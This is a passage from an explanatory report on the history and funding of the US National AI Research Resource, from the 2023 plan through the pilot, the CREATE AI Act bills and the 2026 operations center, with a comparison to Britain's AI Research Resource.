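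Most academic research on foundation models does not involve pre-training, the initial training of a model from scratch. Hao and colleagues classified 13 percent of the papers they studied as work on pre-training, 36 percent as work on adapting existing models and 49 percent as work on running them. Only the pre-training papers reported significantly more GPUs than the rest, and even a small lab can do some pre-training. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100 GPUs could reproduce Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days.

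Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can also use models with published parameters. A NAIRR of the planned size would have helped with this work, but no amount of public compute gives outsiders the access they need to audit a company's closed model. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommended both public computing and arrangements for outside researchers and auditors to examine company models.

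### Conditions on access

Besiroglu and colleagues wanted public compute to go first to work that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability, safety and security. Cary had made a similar recommendation to the Task Force, adding privacy and equity. The Task Force agreed that a NAIRR could help with auditing, testing and AI safety, but it designed a general service that would also support many other kinds of research. A narrower service would be easier to justify on safety grounds, but it would do less for students and scientists who just needed computing power. The danger from new models trained on the NAIRR was probably modest, since no team would have had enough compute to match the leading companies.

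Civil liberties groups worried more about the people whose records researchers would use and the people whom the resulting systems would be used to judge. The ACLU complained in 2021 that the Task Force had too little expertise in civil rights and had left the subject to a single working group late in its schedule. The Task Force later heard from specialists, including Deborah Raji, whose work the ACLU had cited, but none of them became members.

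The ACLU also wanted the NAIRR to hold the data behind government prediction tools, such as those that assess defendants before trial or screen families for child welfare agencies. Outsiders could then check the tools for discrimination. But such data can include jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health records, so making it available to auditors also creates a privacy risk. AI Now and Data & Society wanted to pause the whole project until there were proven ways to manage such risks. The Task Force instead planned a separate secure zone that would open later. This seems a reasonable compromise, although it left the hardest details to the future operator.

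AI Now and Data & Society also raised the concern that a company could take a model academics had built for one purpose and use it for another. The plan did not really solve this problem. Reviewers can approve a project and check what leaves the system, but they have little control afterward.

### Britain's public machines

The UK's publicly funded AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two university supercomputers, Isambard-AI at Bristol and Dawn at Cambridge. London Economics evaluated the early results for the government, and *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, November 2026) described the consultancy's findings.

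London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" for a government infrastructure project. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. That last figure relies on users' own judgments, so it is better evidence that people valued the machines than of what would have happened without them.

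The machines are becoming outdated, but more slowly than Etchemendy's warning would suggest. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. Capacity met demand during the period London Economics studied, but there were early signs of strain as a government-backed fund began giving startups computing time.

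Technopolis, another consultancy working for the government, estimated that national facilities meet about 15 percent of the UK's demand for advanced AI computing, and just under a third of the demand from academics. It expects total demand to grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031, while the government plans to expand the AI Research Resource to 20 times its 2025 size by 2030. If the forecast is right and the government meets its target, national facilities will probably meet a smaller share of demand than they do now.

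## From the plan to the pilot and the operations center, 2023 to 2026

Congress did not pass the Task Force's draft bill, so the optional pilot was the first part of the plan to go ahead. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order gave NSF 90 days to launch a NAIRR pilot with other agencies, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. NSF launched the pilot in January 2024, a year after the White House published the plan.

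A president can redirect agencies' existing resources, but only Congress can give them more money. Congress had appropriated nothing for the NAIRR, according to NSF's 2024 slides, *NAIRR Pilot IIS Office Hours*. NSF therefore relied on computers the government already funded and on contributions from companies and nonprofits. One of its aims was to gain experience for designing the full service.

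### What the partners supplied

The partners gave more than computing time. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) lists cloud credits, software, datasets, open models, access to closed models through programming interfaces, online notebooks for students, and expert help. Antypas headed NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which leads the agency's work on research computing. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) counts 14 federal agencies, including NSF, and 26 companies and nonprofits as partners. The companies included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

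Researchers could also use the pilot to try alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs. The Energy Department's Argonne laboratory offered a testbed with chips from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq, and the San Diego center had 42 machines with eight Intel AI chips each, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025).

NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company that joined later, had promised one million hours on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. That is enough to run about 114 of the chips for a year, but only about half a percent of the annual GPU-hours in the plan's opening target, although an H100 is roughly three times as fast as the older A100.

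All private contributions to the pilot were voluntary. Under the plan, agencies would have paid providers for up to six years, and critics feared that much of this money would go to the big cloud companies. The pilot largely avoided that problem, but it left researchers dependent on what companies chose to donate and for how long.

### How projects got resources

Researchers requested large allocations with a three-page proposal that justified the amount by the work's scientific significance and computing needs. They could let the staff choose a machine for them. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* said the staff would look for room elsewhere if a good project needed more than its chosen machine could offer. NSF later added start-up requests for capped amounts of resources, which needed only a short description and led to an award within two weeks. The Task Force had proposed nearly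 the same kind of request. Teachers could apply separately for classroom resources.

The first call for proposals was limited to safe, secure and trustworthy AI. NSF and the Energy Department chose 35 projects in that round, MeriTalk reported in 2024. NSF then opened the pilot to other research and to teaching. It is unclear what share of the computing has gone to safety since then.

Safety work continued. Two of the five projects featured in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* were about the security or inner workings of AI models, though NSF picked the projects as highlights and they may not be typical. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette studied whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into hiding malicious code in otherwise normal-looking programs. A team at Northeastern University is building a service that will let researchers examine the internal computations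 of large language models.

KnotGym, a Cornell University project that received a start-up allocation, is a simulated 3D environment for testing how well AI systems understand physical objects. A model sees images of a rope and tries to untie it, tie it, or turn one knot into another. The researchers used the pilot's computers to train and test several kinds of AI on a variety of knots. The models did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex. The team presented the work in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

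This small award produced a useful result, which robotics researchers can use to see where current methods fail. The work needed far less compute than training a frontier model. It is hard to know whether the team could have found the computing time elsewhere.

### Use, demand and evidence of results

Antypas reported that by April 2025 researchers had made more than 600 requests and NSF had approved 350 projects. The gap is only a rough sign of unmet demand, because it could include weak proposals and requests still under review, and it leaves out people who never applied. About 80 percent of the partners' resources were in use, so some were idle despite high demand, probably partly because it was hard to match people to suitable machines. Antypas's lessons from the first year included the need for constant coordination between partners and users.

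Agencies had supplied resources to 266 projects and industry to 172, with some projects using both. Antypas considered the public-private mix much richer than public resources alone. There was also demand in the first year for secure systems that could handle sensitive data. Trusted data was still hard to get, which fits the ACLU's earlier warning that compute alone would not be enough.

According to NSF, the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by its second anniversary, with users in every state, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. The plan aimed to serve as many as 50,000 researchers and students when the NAIRR opened. Even if every team had ten members, the pilot would have reached only about 12,000 people in two years.

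In September 2026, NSF reported over 800 research projects, and *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement from the San Diego center, reported about 900 research teams and educators. These totals don't necessarily conflict, because the second includes people who used the pilot for teaching.

These counts don't show how much computing each project received, whether its researchers were new to AI, or what would have happened without the pilot. NSF said that many teams would have found their research difficult or impossible without it, which is plausible, but NSF didn't compare them with similar teams that went without. Many users were already established enough to have grants, since Antypas listed 11 federal agencies that funded their research.

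No independent evaluation of the pilot seems to exist, although Britain commissioned one for its AI Research Resource. The nearest American equivalent is *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, a 2026 study of NSF's whole computing strategy. NSF requested it from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and the study committee included Michael Norman, a former Task Force member. According to the study, the number of researchers who need advanced computing and the cost of hardware are both growing faster than public investment. The committee wanted NSF to work more with other agencies and vendors, and to focus on what researchers need but cannot get from their own institutions.

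### A change of president and three bills

The CREATE AI Act would establish the NAIRR in law. In 2024 the U.S. Senate's commerce committee and the House science committee each approved a version, but that Congress ended without passing one.

In 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order. An NSF spokesman said that year that the pilot was still running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The Trump administration then endorsed the NAIRR in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, and NSF cited that endorsement when it invited proposals for an operations center.

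The NAIRR probably survived because politicians could support it for different reasons. When senators reintroduced the bill in April 2026, Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, spoke of "democratizing access to AI." Todd Young, a Republican, said the country could not cede leadership in AI to China. The original campaign for a research cloud had used the same two arguments.

The House Science Committee reports that it replaced the text of H.R. 2385, the House version of the bill, and approved it 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. Under the new text, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), NSF's director would establish the NAIRR only after finding that the pilot was successful. The bill has no test for success and no deadline, so the director would have wide discretion. NSF would have to review the NAIRR's resources for ethics, privacy, security, safety and civil rights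 concerns. The committee dropped the interagency steering group included in the U.S. Congress text of 2025.

The U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), or S. 4441, would give NSF less discretion over whether to act, requiring it to establish the NAIRR within one year regardless of its view of the pilot. An office inside NSF would oversee the NAIRR and could hire outside organizations to do the work. The bill has rules to keep foreign governments from exploiting the research, but no ethics or privacy review like the one in the House bill. It was still in committee in June, according to BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026).

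The version closest to the Task Force's design is part of a much larger discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also leads H.R. 2385, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It includes an interagency steering group, an Operating Entity and an outside evaluator. It would also reserve a "significant percentage" of the computing for projects on AI safety and security or other topics in the public interest, and give them priority when demand exceeds supply. Besiroglu and colleagues had wanted public compute to favor this kind of work.

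But the larger draft is also more controversial because it would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July, House members introduced another part of the draft, on audits of leading AI developers, as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

None of the three texts specifies an amount of funding for the NAIRR, whereas the Task Force's bill would have authorized $440 million a year. The Great American AI Act would let the NAIRR accept private donations. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie argued in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* that H.R. 2385 would finally give universities and nonprofits the tools they need. That seems too optimistic for a bill without funding, although a permanent legal basis might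 make it easier to ask for money later.

As of August 2026, the full House had not yet voted on H.R. 2385, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

A reported $400 million increase in NSF's NAIRR funding for fiscal 2026 looks doubtful. The agency's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which supports research computing for every field of science, spent $249 million in fiscal 2025, according to NSF (2026). An extra $400 million would have more than doubled the office's budget.

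### The operations center and the regional hubs

NSF invited proposals for the NAIRR Operations Center in September 2025 and announced a year later that the San Diego Supercomputer Center had won. San Diego will receive $35 million over five years and work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Frank Würthwein, who had represented San Diego at a Task Force meeting in 2021, directs the Operations Center. Dan Stanzione, a former Task Force member, still heads the Texas center.

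The operations center will coordinate the providers, build a new portal, connect datasets and models to the computers, and train and support users. It will also set up a forum where users can elect their own leaders and report problems. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) bars the center from using the award to buy or run the computers that researchers use, to do its own research, or to hold competitions for new resources.

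The center's new portal should replace the pilot's within 12 months. By then the center must also have a plan for allocations and user support, which separately funded teams now handle for the pilot. NSF expects any transfer of this work to be complete after 24 months, when it will review the center's performance.

More computing may come from the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a $100 million program that NSF announced in August 2026. Partnerships of state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will give researchers and students in their regions access to computing and training. The operations center will coordinate with the hubs and with NSF's data programs. NSF announced that one of the data programs had awarded $83 million for data infrastructure.

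The center is also linked to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Ashley Atkins, the center's deputy director, said the center would help the mission by giving more researchers access to computing, data and training. She did not mention any shared budget or machines, so for now the two seem to be linked mainly by a common purpose.

### How the result compares with the plan

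| | The plan of January 2023 | The NAIRR in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | About $60 million a year | $7 million a year for the center, plus separately funded pilot teams |
| Resources | $375 million a year from several agencies | Existing public machines, donations and separate NSF programs |
| Timetable | Operator chosen within a year, opening after 21 months | Pilot in January 2024, operator in September 2026 |
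| Control | Interagency committee approves the budget and chooses the operator | NSF oversees the center, with input from other agencies |
| Sensitive data | A separate secure zone | Demonstration projects |
| Ethics review | An advisory board and criteria for projects | No ethics board among the center's listed duties |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million a year | Optional |

The plan's $60 million would have covered allocations, security and support for tens of thousands of users, while the center starts with a narrower job, so the difference in operating money is smaller than it looks. But the center may take over the pilot's remaining work within two years, and it will need more staff as the service grows. NSF has said it could expand the center's duties if money is available.

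The lack of money for resources matters more. The center, the regional hubs and the data awards total $218 million over several years. The plan proposed spending about twice that in a single year.

NSF is also paying for a much larger project, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which the Texas center leads. Antypas put its total funding at about $457 million and expected it to open in fiscal 2027. It could serve as the very large machine the Task Force wanted, and Stanzione expects NAIRR users to rely on it for large projects. But they will have to share it with every other science.

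NSF now has more control than the Task Force intended. The center's agreement is with NSF alone, though other agencies can send staff to the NSF office that supervises the center, and agencies on the NAIRR's steering committee can advise on strategy. This makes responsibility clearer, but NSF could neglect researchers who depend on other agencies, a risk the Task Force worried about with any single agency.

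The pilot tried out secure environments for sensitive data, and the center must set security requirements for users and providers. NSF did not ask the center to build the separate secure zone that the Task Force proposed. Researchers who want to study medical or government records may therefore have to wait longer than those who use public data.

The goals have changed too. The Task Force wanted to increase the diversity of talent in AI, and the pilot's classroom program still had that aim in August 2024, according to AIwire (2024). By April 2025, Antypas's list of national goals instead included expanding the AI workforce and training the next generation of researchers. The center similarly aims to speed up discovery, expand the workforce and train it better, make more use of public and private resources, and advance AI interpretability, security and trust.

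NSF still wants the center to reach people who have not heard of the NAIRR, and it suggests geographic reach as one measure of success. The center could do well on that measure by serving more states, even if the mix of people doing AI research hardly changed.
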